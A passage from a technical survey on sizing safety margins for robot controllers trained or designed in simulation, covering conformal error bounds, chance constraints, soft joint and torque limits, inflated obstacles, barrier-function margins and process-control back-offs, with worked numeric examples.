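Akella and colleagues applied this rule to the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory with small wheeled robots, and to the quadruped. For each sample, they picked a random position, drove the robot to within 0.1 m of it and recorded the state. They then sent a random speed and turning rate and compared the result with the unicycle model after 0.033 s on the Robotarium or 0.1 s on the quadruped. They held the command for 1.65 s on the Robotarium and 1 s on the quadruped to move the robot away and make the next sample nearly independent.

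The largest of 600 errors measured on the Robotarium was 0.198. The sampling rule gives 95% confidence that this bound covers at least 99.5% of new errors. The team collected 2,400 errors in total and confirmed that 0.198 was above their 99.5th percentile. For the quadruped, they took 100 samples, enough for 97% coverage, and did not collect a larger set to check the bound.

The value 0.198 combines position errors in metres with a heading error in radians. A Robotarium robot can drive at most 0.0066 m in 0.033 s, so most of the 0.198 is probably heading error. But the bound still allows a position error of 0.198 m in a single step, 30 times the distance the robot can drive. Separate bounds for position and heading would probably have been much tighter.

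The team then added random errors within the bound to the unicycle model and tested controllers in simulation. In the Robotarium scenarios, the robot had to reach one of three goals among ten fixed and three moving obstacles. The quadruped had one goal and five fixed obstacles. Under the same sampling rule, 300 random scenarios without a crash establish a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. The team tried at least ten controllers per robot, which raises the odds that a poor one passes by luck, but 20,000 further simulations of the final controllers were consistent with the result.

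These simulations drew each error uniformly from the allowed range, so successive errors pointed in different directions and largely cancelled. In a worst-case test, the errors would push the robot towards an obstacle at every step. No controller could pass that test with this bound, because the robot cannot drive back 0.198 m in one step. The 99% therefore holds for errors that behave like uniform random noise, but the measurements show only how large the errors are.

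On hardware, the controllers succeeded without retuning in 40 further random scenarios on the Robotarium and 10 on the quadruped. At 95% confidence, ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26%, because a quadruped that failed that often would still have a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Forty successes rule out rates above 7%. Establishing a 99% success rate on hardware alone would have taken 299 runs without a failure. The team reports no hardware runs with a controller designed without the error bound, so we don't know how much the bound contributed.

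### Covering a whole run

The bound's coverage applies to one step, but the simulated scenarios lasted up to 200. If errors were independent, a bound with 99.5% coverage per step would hold throughout 200 steps in only 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, of runs. With the quadruped's 97% coverage, it would hold in about 0.2%. The tube's guarantee assumes that no error exceeds the bound, although feedback may correct a single larger error in time to prevent a collision.

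One remedy is to limit the probability of exceedance at each step to α/N, which keeps the probability of any exceedance in a run of N steps at or below α, even if the errors depend on each other. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes this option for a robot that balances on a ball and predicts the paths of moving obstacles, and notes that it makes the margins larger. For 95% coverage over a run of 200 steps, each step needs 99.975% coverage, which by the sampling rule takes about 12,000 independent measurements.

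The other remedy is to record whole runs and keep only the worst error from each. By the same rule, the largest of 59 such values covers the worst error of a new run with 95% probability, at 95% confidence. The runs must be independent, but the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. This method saves no robot time, since 59 runs of 200 steps contain 11,800 measurements.

Prediction errors grow with the number of steps ahead, so the worst error usually comes at the end of a run. A bound based on it would be unnecessarily wide at the start. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, therefore divide each error by its typical size σ before taking the maximum:

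R = max |eₖ,ᵢ| / σₖ,ᵢ

Here eₖ,ᵢ is the error in variable i after k steps, and the maximum is over all steps and variables. σ comes from the data that trained the model, and R comes from separate calibration runs. If q is a suitable bound on R, the margin for each step and variable is qσₖ,ᵢ. For example, if q = 2.5 and the typical error σ is 1 cm after one step and 5 cm after ten, the margins are 2.5 cm and 12.5 cm. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also optimises the weights of such a score to obtain tighter bounds.

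To choose q, Kim and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that takes a slightly enlarged quantile of the measured values. They sort the scores of n calibration runs and choose the one with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. The method assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with probability 95% it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score. The whole new run then stays within the margins.

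The method was tested in simulation on a car and a tractor-trailer that park using camera images. A safety shield checked each plan against the margins and switched to a stopping manoeuvre when necessary. The vehicles broke no constraints in 288 trials. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the margins from that of the stopping manoeuvre.

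The coverage also applies only to plans that resemble the calibration runs. A planner compares many candidates and picks the one that looks best, which may look best because the model is wrong about it. Kim and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once. It extends to the chosen plan only if that plan also meets the exchangeability assumption.

### A conformal margin for each prediction step

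An engineer can also apply the conformal rule to each prediction step separately. Xu and colleagues collect the multi-step errors of their building model and use the same quantile at each step k as the margin rₖ. The rooms must stay between 19 and 24 °C, so the controller plans for temperatures between 19 + rₖ and 24 − rₖ. Once rₖ exceeds 2.5 °C, no allowed temperature remains.

The probability guarantee covers only the next step, because the controller applies one command and then measures the building again. If the plan meets the tightened limits with probability p, the real temperatures meet the original limits with probability at least p − α. This guarantee doesn't depend on the margins for later steps, but those margins affect the rest of the plan and therefore the command the controller applies now. In a stress test in a detailed building simulator, tightening removed all temperature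 violations for the two learned controllers and 99.4% for MPC.

The conformal rule needs 19 runs for 95% coverage, compared with 59 for the sampling rule. But the conformal rule's 95% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 99 runs per set and continuous errors, about one set in twenty gives a bound that covers less than 91% of errors.

The 95% is also an average over situations. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee does not apply to any particular transition. If a robot spends 90% of its time on dry floor and 10% on wet floor, a bound that always holds on the dry floor and half the time on the wet floor has 95% coverage. If the obstacles are on the wet floor, the bound holds only half the time near them.

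Exchangeability can also fail during operation. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) deals with a model that keeps learning while the robot moves, so the errors change over time and depend on the path. The method accumulates the error over a moving time window and updates the bound as new measurements arrive. Such online methods raise the bound after an error exceeds it and lower it slightly otherwise, so the long-run share of errors above the bound approaches α.

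Long-run coverage is weaker than coverage of a whole run. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) notes that adaptive methods provide no simultaneous coverage. A bound could be too small throughout one run in twenty and still reach 95% coverage in the long run.

### Margins from a probability distribution

Under a chance constraint, the margin does not have to cover the largest possible error. Suppose the deviation e from the plan is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes the spread of each variable and how the variables vary together. To keep h·x ≤ b with probability 1 − δ, the planned state z must satisfy

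h·z ≤ b − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)·√(hᵀΣh)

The square root is the standard deviation of e in the direction of the limit. Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations needed, which is 1.64 for δ = 5% and 3.09 for δ = 0.1%.

If the one-step error in the wall example has a standard deviation of 0.01 m and K = −0.5, the deviation from the plan settles at a standard deviation of 0.0115 m. The margin is then 1.9 cm for δ = 5% and 3.6 cm for δ = 0.1%, compared with 4 cm for a tube built on a hard bound of 0.02 m. Like the conformal margins above, the 1.9 cm and 3.6 cm margins apply to each step separately.

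The savings depend on the shape of the distribution, and real errors often include rare large ones. Suppose that on 1% of steps a wheel slips and the robot overshoots by 0.10 m, while the other errors keep their standard deviation of 0.01 m. Under a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the 99.9% point of the one-step error is about 0.045 m. Every slip exceeds this bound, so violations occur on about 1% of steps instead of the intended 0.1%.

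The formula also assumes that the model is right on average. A wrong mass or friction coefficient pushes the robot the same way at every step, and its effect does not cancel. Balim, Carron and colleagues (2024), in *From Data to Predictive Control*, deal with this by estimating the parameters ϑ of a linear model from recorded data and computing a region that should contain the true values:

(ϑ − ϑ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ϑ − ϑ̂) ≤ χ²

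Here ϑ̂ is the estimate, Σ its estimated covariance and χ² a value from the chi-squared distribution. At 95% probability, the region extends 1.96 standard deviations for a single parameter but 4.28 for ten parameters together. Their controller must respect its chance constraints for every parameter value in the region. They demonstrate the controller on a simulated system of springs, masses and dampers. The region is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and they assume it is a good approximation when data are finite.

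Recorded disturbances can replace the Gaussian assumption. In *Data-driven Tube-Based Stochastic Predictive Control*, Kerz, Teutsch and colleagues (2021) use the equation for the deviation to calculate how far each recorded disturbance sequence pushes the state towards the limit. They then choose the smallest margin that covers all but a permitted number of the sequences. They use a separate worst-case margin for measurement noise because its bound is known. The method assumes a linear system and enough recordings to represent future disturbances. They test it in simulation.

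### Error sets consistent with the data

If a known limit on the noise always holds, an engineer can avoid probabilities by keeping every model that could have produced the data. Suppose the robot's next position is x + bu + w, where x is its current position, u is the command, b is the unknown strength of its drive, and w is noise of at most 0.02 m in either direction. A command of 0.10 m moves the robot 0.09 m, so b must lie between 0.7 and 1.1. A second command of 0.10 m moves it 0.115 m, so b must also lie between 0.95 and 1.35. Only values from 0.95 to 1.1 fit both measurements.

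If the nominal model uses b = 1, its error at the full command of 0.10 m is at most 0.01 m from the drive plus 0.02 m from the noise. This bound of 0.03 m always holds, so it can support a hard constraint. More data can narrow the range of b but can't reduce the 0.02 m from the noise.

*Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Wang and Angeli, 2026) uses such a set of models to compute the tube and the tightened limits from noisy data. The controller predicts future motion as a weighted average of recorded stretches of motion. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the noise in the average cannot exceed the noise limit for a single measurement. However, the controller can only plan motions that are averages of recorded ones, so it may not find a feasible plan.

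The controller is proven to always stay within its limits if the system is linear and the noise bound is correct. The proof covers only sensor noise, and disturbances to the motion itself, such as a slipping wheel, are left for future work. The method is tested on numerical examples. On a real robot, the noise bound would have to come from measurements, so the question of coverage arises again.

### Bounds that vary with state and command

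The bound that Wullt and colleagues fitted for a Franka arm varies only with speed and acceleration. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, give a more general construction, the simulation-gap function γ(x, u). They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed physics simulator that they assume is close to reality, so the function leaves out any difference between the simulator and the hardware.

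They first choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance ε of a sample. From each one they apply every command in a finite list to both models and record the difference in the next state. They then choose some basis functions p(x, u), such as polynomials, and look for weights q such that q·p(x, u) is at least as large as every recorded difference. Among all such weights, a convex optimisation finds those with the smallest maximum. The difference may be larger between the samples, so they add a correction:

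γ(x, u) = q·p(x, u) + (L₁ + L₂)ε

L₁ limits how fast the true difference can change from one state to the next, and L₂ does the same for the fitted function. If both are correct, the bound holds for every state and command. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate L₁ from data, so the bound can fail if that estimate is too low.

The correction can make up most of the error bound. For a simulated pendulum with ε = 0.0056, it contributes 0.041 to the bound on angular velocity error, which peaks at 0.066. Reducing ε from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the peak from 0.203 to 0.056. This fivefold reduction requires a grid with 25 times as many points, because the pendulum has two state variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, so halving ε would require 16,384 times as many points.

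For a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the function allows a position error of about 0.063 m per 0.01 s step, although the robot can drive at most 0.01 m in that time. The paper reports that a controller designed with this function works in the simulator. It omits the implementation details, so it is unclear how the controller can work despite a worst-case error about six times the distance the robot can drive in one step.

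A poor choice of basis functions can also make the bound too large. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replace them with a neural network, which can take almost any shape. But a network that can change quickly between samples needs a larger correction. For a simulated robot with omnidirectional wheels, the fitted position gap was at most 0.11 m, and the correction for the network's rate of change adds about 0.17 m. They don't compare the network with basis functions on the same robot, so its advantage is unproven.

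Both constructions assume that the simulator always produces the same next state from the same state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, drop this assumption, after finding that random variation in the simulator made a TurtleBot with the earlier kind of controller hit obstacles in some runs. They repeat each command 1,000 times from each sample state and work with the average next state. The new function is

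γ(x, u) = q·p(x, u) + Lε + δ₂

The fitted part must now exceed each recorded difference by an extra δ₁. Together, δ₁ and δ₂ allow for the error in averages of 1,000 runs. By Chebyshev's inequality, such an average differs from the true mean by more than δ₁ with probability at most M/(1,000δ₁²), where M bounds the variance of the next state.

The paper gives a 95.95% guarantee for the TurtleBot, but its printed constants do not reproduce that figure. With M = 0.007 and δ₁ = 0.01, the formula gives a 7% failure probability for one position coordinate, not the 0.28% the paper lists.

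A more basic problem is that γ bounds only the error of the average next state. If the robot overshoots by 5 cm half the time and stops 5 cm short the other half, the average error is zero, but without a margin the robot would go too far in half of its runs. Sangeerth and colleagues leave guarantees for individual trajectories to future work.

Conformal prediction can bound individual errors with a margin that varies with x and u. The engineer trains a second model to estimate the typical error size σ(x, u), divides each measured error by this estimate, and takes the conformal quantile q of the results. The margin is qσ(x, u). If the second model underestimates every error by half, the margin stays the same because q doubles. But if it underestimates errors only on wet floors, the margin is too small there and too large elsewhere.

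*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) uses a bound of this type in robust MPC. The bound is an ellipsoid rather than a single number, so it can be wider in some directions than in others. The method assumes that model error is similar for nearby states and commands.

The quality of the calibration data matters as much as the method. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) trains its model on one fixed dataset and draws a separate one for calibration. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) takes its calibration data from the same expert demonstrations that trained the model. This keeps the data similar to the situations the planner encounters, but models usually make smaller errors on data they were trained on, so the resulting bounds may be too small. Its calibration sets contain between 80,000 and 200,000 transitions, far more than the sampling rule requires for 99.9% coverage,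 but the experiments target only 90% coverage on two of the three tasks and 60% on the third, a rope task.

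## How are limits and safe sets shrunk when a policy is trained in simulation?

A learned policy has no explicit plan to constrain, so engineers build the stricter limit into its training simulation. Often they only need to change a number, such as an obstacle's radius, a joint's range or a motor's maximum torque.

### Soft joint limits

Most robot joints have a mechanical stop at each end of their range, and hitting it hard can damage the joint. Training environments therefore often include soft limits inside the mechanical ones. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.assets.articulation.articulation_cfg*, part of a framework for training robots in simulation, multiplies each joint's range by a factor to define a safety region. This region doesn't affect the simulated physics, but an engineer can, for example, end an episode when a joint leaves it. The default factor of 1.0 leaves no margin.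 LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, from a similar framework for legged robots, lists soft limits on joint position, speed and torque, which also default to 1.

The factor is 0.9 in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.honey_badger_walking*, which trains a quadruped called Honey Badger, so 5% of each joint's range is left free at each end. A joint with a range of 2 rad gets a margin of 0.1 rad at each end and one with a range of 4 rad gets 0.2 rad, even if the model error is the same for both. As and colleagues used a stricter factor of 0.75 in their tests on a Unitree Go1 quadruped.

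The Honey Badger code penalizes violations of the soft joint limits but doesn't prevent them. The policy loses 10 points per second for each radian a joint is past its soft limit, and it gains up to 1 point per second for moving at the commanded speed. An excess of 0.1 rad therefore cancels the full speed reward, and an excess of 0.01 rad cancels a tenth of it. If a slightly longer leg swing adds more reward than that smaller penalty removes, the best policy uses up part of the margin in simulation, leaving less for hardware. The code also clips each step's total reward at zero, so once the penalties have cancelled the rewards, a larger violation doesn't reduce that step's reward any further.

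Other soft limits act on the robot itself. The *joint_limits::SoftJointLimits Struct Reference* for ros2_control, a robot-control library, defines the soft limit as the position where a safety controller starts to restrict the joint. A GitHub description of a TIAGo robot sets these limits 0.07 rad inside each end of an arm joint's range.

*Towards bridging the gap* (2025) uses the same kind of restriction in simulation and on hardware. Its policy commands target joint positions, and the motor pushes harder the further a joint is from its target. If the target were beyond the stop, the motor would keep pushing the joint into the stop. To prevent this, the controller gradually moves such a target back to the stop as the joint moves through a band near it. Suppose the band runs from 1.0 rad to the stop at 1.2 rad, and the policy commands 1.6 rad. The controller reduces the target to 1.4 rad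 when the joint reaches 1.1 rad, and to 1.2 rad when the joint reaches the stop, so the motor no longer pushes outwards. The policy can adapt to the restriction because it is also active during training.

### Torque and speed limits

An engineer needs to know a motor's limit before adding a margin to it. *Booster Lab* (2026) measured how much torque the motors of a Booster T1 humanoid can produce at different speeds, and used the bend in each measured curve to set the simulated torque and speed limits, for example 60 N·m and 12.57 rad/s at the knee. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) described the feasible combinations of torque and speed with linear inequalities and clipped the policy's torque commands to satisfy them. Both methods make the nominal model more accurate without adding a margin.

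*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained the Solo-12 quadruped without a safety margin. The robot's motors should not apply more than 3 N·m, and training used exactly that limit. When a simulated torque exceeded it, the algorithm scaled down all the reward the robot could still earn in that run. The reduction grew with the size of the violation relative to the largest recent one, up to a maximum that rose from 5% to 25% during training. For example, if the largest recent excess was 1 N·m, a torque of 3.5 N·m late in training, when the maximum was 25%, would reduce the remaining reward by 12.5%.

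On hardware, the robot climbed a slope, a platform about as high as its body, and stairs, both from the front and sideways. The team tested four separately trained policies for each version of the method, with ten attempts per obstacle. The version that rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed exceeded the 3 N·m torque limit 0.5% of the time and succeeded in 79.4% of attempts. The version that treated the commanded speed as another constraint exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time and succeeded in 90.6%. On the platform, these violations rose to 1.1% and 3.4%, respectively. The team didn't train a policy with a limit below 3 N·m, so we don't know how many violations a margin would have prevented.

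*General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) scales the policy's output for each joint of a Unitree G1, and presents this as a way to respect the torque limits. If a joint is at rest in its default position, an output of 1 shifts its target position just far enough to command a quarter of the maximum torque. However, the torque also depends on the joint's actual position and velocity, so the scaling alone does not guarantee a 75% margin.

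Engineers can also restrict the commands sent to the real robot. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) capped the commanded speed of two walking robots during hardware tests to keep them stable and safe. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) describes a method that lets engineers use different constraint settings in training and on the robot, so they can adjust a margin after training.

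Of the limits in this table, only those of the Booster T1 come from measured motor behaviour, and they include no margin:

| Robot | Limit used | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Honey Badger quadruped (MushroomRL) | 90% of each joint's range | Fixed factor in the code |
| Unitree Go1 quadruped (As and colleagues) | 75% of each joint's range | Fixed factor |
| TIAGo arm joint (GitHub) | 0.07 rad inside each end of the range | Fixed distance in the robot description |
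| Solo-12 quadruped (Chane-Sane and colleagues) | 3 N·m of torque | Motor limit, no margin |
| Booster T1 humanoid (*Booster Lab*) | 60 N·m and 12.57 rad/s at the knee | Measured motor curve, no margin |
| Unitree Go2 quadruped and H1 humanoid (*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*) | Commanded speed of 0.8 m/s and 0.5 m/s | Chosen by hand |

### Inflated obstacles and a quadrotor study

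To add a margin around obstacles, an engineer can enlarge either the obstacles or the robot in simulation. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) trains a wheeled robot to avoid obstacles as if the robot were a 1.06 m by 0.90 m rectangle. To get these dimensions, the team measured the real robot's chassis and added what they call an empirical safety margin, which they did not derive from a model error.

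Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, measured a quantity that could set the size of such a margin. They trained a policy to fly a small drone at up to 1 m/s between four vertical cylinders with a radius of 0.7 m. In their tests, they counted a collision when the drone's centre entered a cylinder, so the margin would need extra clearance for the drone's size.

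The training constraint already favours some clearance, because the cost of each step rises as the drone approaches a cylinder and the limit on this cost corresponds to about 26 cm. But the limit applies to a smoothed maximum over all steps and runs, so it tolerates brief or rare close passes. In 10,240 new scenarios in the training simulator, the drone always reached its goal, but its centre entered a cylinder in 0.44% of them. In 5% of the scenarios, it came within 1.8 cm of a cylinder or entered one, which leaves little room for model error.

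A policy trained instead with a fixed penalty for approaching obstacles stayed at least 66.5 cm away from them in 95% of the same scenarios. However, when Tan and colleagues doubled the number of cylinders and placed them closer together, this policy reached only 58.3% of its goals, compared with 99.0% for theirs.

The team then moved their policy, without further training, to Gazebo, a simulator with more detailed physics, and connected it to the PX4 flight controller. Over 100 trajectories, the mean deepest incursion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst reached 97.1 mm. The team suspects that unmodelled noise and differences in how the flight controller responds caused the increase.

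They suggest that inflating obstacles by a corresponding margin during training could absorb this difference, but they did not train or test a policy this way. A margin equal to the mean incursion would be too small for runs with deeper incursions, so the worst case is a better starting point. Rounding the worst case up to 10 cm would mean training with cylinders of 0.8 m instead of 0.7 m, which would narrow the smallest training gap from 1.4 m to 1.2 m.

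By the earlier sampling rule, the largest of 100 independent incursions covers at least 97% of new ones with 95% confidence. This applies only to the same policy in Gazebo, because a retrained policy may choose different paths and the real drone's physics differs from Gazebo's. Engineers could avoid retraining by giving the policy larger obstacle radii on the real drone, since it receives each obstacle's radius as an input.

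The hardware flights used no inflation margin either. The team flew a tenth of the Gazebo test cases, or about ten flights, without an incursion. As with the quadruped's ten successful runs, this rules out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence. They then flew a continuous 12-leg circuit around four cylinders of radius 0.71 m, with corridors as narrow as 1.01 m. The drone reached all 12 goals but entered a cylinder by up to 8 cm on one leg.

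In these flights, a Vicon motion-capture system helped track the drone, which reduced sensing error. The policy avoided virtual cylinders that the physical obstacles only approximated, so the drone did not necessarily touch an obstacle during the 8 cm intrusion.

### A margin from a barrier function

Instead of measuring incursions, an engineer can calculate the margin from a bound on the speed error. This calculation uses a barrier function h(x), which is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle in metres. The controller chooses commands that satisfy

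h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. With α = 2 per second, a robot 1 m from the obstacle may approach at up to 2 m/s, and a robot 0.1 m away at up to 0.2 m/s. At the boundary h is zero, so the robot may not approach any further.

Suppose the controller enforces this condition in the nominal model, but model error can lower h′ by up to c. On the real robot, the condition becomes

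h′ ≥ −αh − c

The right-hand side is zero at h = −c/α and positive below it, so h has to rise when it is below −c/α. A robot that starts in the safe set can therefore leave it, but h never falls below −c/α. If the robot approaches up to c = 0.1 m/s faster than commanded and α = 2 per second, it can end up 0.1/2 = 0.05 m inside the obstacle.

To prevent this, the controller must keep h above c/α in the nominal model. It does so by enforcing

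h′ ≥ −α(h − c/α)

Subtracting the worst error c from the right-hand side leaves −αh, so the real robot satisfies the original condition. In the example, the nominal robot stops 5 cm from the obstacle. If the real robot drifts closer, the controller commands it to back away. The commanded speed reaches 0.1 m/s at the obstacle's surface, which cancels the worst error. For a cylindrical obstacle, the margin is equivalent to adding 5 cm to the radius.

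This is the tube calculation in another form. If the controller acts every 0.01 s, a speed error of 0.1 m/s produces a position error of w̄ = 0.001 m per step, and the barrier condition keeps a fraction ρ = 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98 of the distance at each step. The earlier formula for the tube's long-run size, w̄/(1 − ρ), also gives 0.05 m.

A larger α reduces the margin but requires harder braking. A robot that approaches as fast as the condition allows must decelerate at α times its speed. At 2 m/s, α = 2 requires 4 m/s², which the robot from the first example achieves only in simulation. On the real floor it brakes at 3.2 m/s², so α can be at most 1.6, and the margin grows to 0.1/1.6, or about 6.3 cm.

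*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) proves a general version of this result for disturbances that add to the command. Kolathaya and Ames point out that engineers already added buffers to their limits but could not estimate how large the buffers should be. Their theorem shows that the state stays in an enlarged safe set, whose extra size depends on the disturbance.

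They also show that a finite c may not exist. Their example is

x′ = −x + x²(u + d)

where x must stay at or below 2, u is the command and d is the disturbance. Without a disturbance, the command u = 0 is safe because x shrinks by itself. But if x starts at 2 and d is constantly 1, x grows without limit, because the effect of the disturbance grows with x². With the command u = −x², the controller pushes back harder as x grows, and x stays at or below 2.25 for the same disturbance. A margin of 0.25 is then enough. An engineer who measures c only near the middle of the safe set could miss this problem.

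### Removing the barrier after training

A safety filter can enforce a barrier condition on the robot by replacing each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the filter only during training in simulation, aiming for a policy that proposes safe actions without it. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the simulator executes the result. An extra reward term discourages proposals that need correction.

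Yang and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid this way, with domain randomization. On hardware, it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. They also prove a bound of the same form as −c/α, but its error term comes from the simulator's finite time steps and shrinks as the steps get shorter. The bound does not include the difference between the simulator and the real robot, so an engineer who wants to cover that has to add the margin c/α to the training filter separately.

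A filter alone may teach the policy little about safety, because the policy never experiences the consequences of the unsafe actions it proposes. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), a policy trained with only a filter learned to reach its goal but not to avoid obstacles, and it drove through them in simulation and real-world tests when the filter was removed. A policy trained with a filter whose influence decayed during training learned first to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacles.

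*HULK* (2026) combines a filter with a penalty in the reward for a humanoid that performs forceful tasks. One part of the penalty grows with the distance between the joint targets the policy proposes and those the filter chooses, and reaches 63% of its maximum at 0.5 rad. *HULK* removes both the filter and the penalty before deployment and acknowledges that the resulting policy does not inherit the barrier's guarantee. The formula c/α therefore guarantees safety only if a filter keeps running on the robot. For a policy without one, c/α is a reasonable training margin, but the engineer still has to test it.

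### Back-offs from process control

Chemical engineers face a similar problem when they train a controller on an imperfect model of a reactor. They use the term back-off for a margin on a constraint, and it can vary over the course of the process. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, find the back-offs by simulating the policy itself. They write each limit as g(xₜ) ≤ 0 and train the policy against

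g(xₜ) + bₜ ≤ 0

where bₜ is the back-off at time t. To choose the first values, they simulate a policy many times with random disturbances and uncertain parameters. At each time, they set bₜ to the difference between a high quantile of g and its mean.

Suppose a reactor must stay below 80 °C. After two hours, the simulated temperatures average 75 °C and 95% of them are below 77 °C, so the back-off is the difference, 2 °C. After eight hours, uncertainty has accumulated. The average is 76 °C and 95% of the temperatures are below 81 °C, so the back-off is 5 °C. The policy then trains against limits of 78 °C at two hours and 75 °C at eight hours.

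These first back-offs are only a guess, because a retrained policy produces a different spread of temperatures. They also cover each point in time separately, whereas Petsagkourakis and colleagues want the policy to meet all limits throughout a run with a chosen probability. They therefore simulate the new policy, count the runs without violations and calculate a lower confidence bound on the success rate. They then adjust the back-offs with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, until this bound is close to the required probability.

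If 960 of 1,000 simulated runs succeed, the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 94.8%, just below a 95% requirement. With 970 successes, the bound is about 96%, so the back-offs could be slightly smaller. A search that tries many back-offs may find one that passes by luck, so the final choice should be tested on a fresh set of simulations. Petsagkourakis and colleagues apply the method to a bioreactor and warn that large back-offs reduce performance and can leave no feasible solution.

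The method covers only the errors that the simulations include. If every simulated reactor cools faster than the real one, running more simulations will not reveal that error. Time-varying back-offs suit robot tasks with a fixed schedule, such as a repeated pick-and-place motion. They make less sense for a walking robot that may meet an obstacle at any moment.

A later method, *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021), calculates the back-offs from a learned model that estimates the mean and variance of each state. It uses the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and variance. For a violation probability of 5%, the margin is 4.36 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 for a Gaussian. In the earlier wall example, where the standard deviation is 1.15 cm, the margin would be 5.0 cm instead of 1.9 cm.

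Such margins keep the process far from its limits, so the paper multiplies them by a tuned factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.38 would reproduce the Gaussian margin. With any factor below 1, the inequality no longer guarantees the stated probability.

### Imitating a tube controller

A policy can also acquire a safety margin by imitating a tube-based predictive controller, as the KUKA arm's network did. But in ordinary imitation learning, the network is trained only on the states the controller visited. A gust of wind can push the robot into other states, and the training data has no examples of how to return from them.

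The tube shows which states the robot may reach besides those in a recorded demonstration. *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021) uses it to add training examples around the demonstration. The tube controller's feedback rule, u = v + K(x − z), gives the command for each added state without solving the planning problem again.

The robot from the earlier example has K = −0.5 and a tube of ±0.04 m. If the plan puts it at 0.80 m with a move of 0.05 m, the feedback rule gives a move of 0.07 m at 0.76 m and 0.03 m at 0.84 m. One planned state therefore yields several examples that train the network to correct the robot's position.

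In tests on a multirotor drone, the network tracked a trajectory in flight under wind-like disturbances after a single demonstration. The method needed fewer demonstrations and was more robust than behaviour cloning, which copies recorded commands, and DAgger, which repeatedly collects the original controller's commands for the states the network reaches. It also outperformed both when they were combined with domain randomization.

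*Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning* (Tagliabue and How, 2022) extends the method to a drone that flies using camera images. The tube also covers sensing errors, and a 3D model of the surroundings helps generate the extra training data. In numerical tests, the method needed about a hundred times fewer demonstrations than existing imitation methods.

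Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, address the simulation-to-reality gap more directly. They collect one demonstration in simulation or a controlled laboratory, then deploy the policy under disturbances it has not encountered. Their experiments include tests on real robots. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) applied a learned tube controller to aerobatic flight.

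A single demonstration is enough only because the training data stay close to one trajectory. The KUKA arm's network needed about 50 million examples, partly because it had to handle many starting positions and targets. The network's own errors add to the model error, as they do on that arm. If the physical model error already accounts for the full 0.02 m per step in the wall example, another 0.005 m of network error raises the required margin from 0.04 m to 0.05 m.

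## How much stricter should the cost budget be in simulation than on the robot?

A margin on the cost budget is harder to size than one on distance, angle, torque or temperature, because a small model error at one step can change the cost of every later step. If the robot's expected cost on hardware must not exceed d, the budget in simulation should be d minus the largest amount by which the real expected cost can exceed the simulated one.

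### From a one-step error to a total cost

With discounting, a cost of 1 at step t counts as γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and the cost of a policy is the expected value of

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a total cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Let V(s) be the policy's expected total cost on the real robot, starting from state s. Let L be the most that V can change per unit of distance between two states. If L is 50 per metre, moving the robot by 1 cm changes V by at most 0.5.

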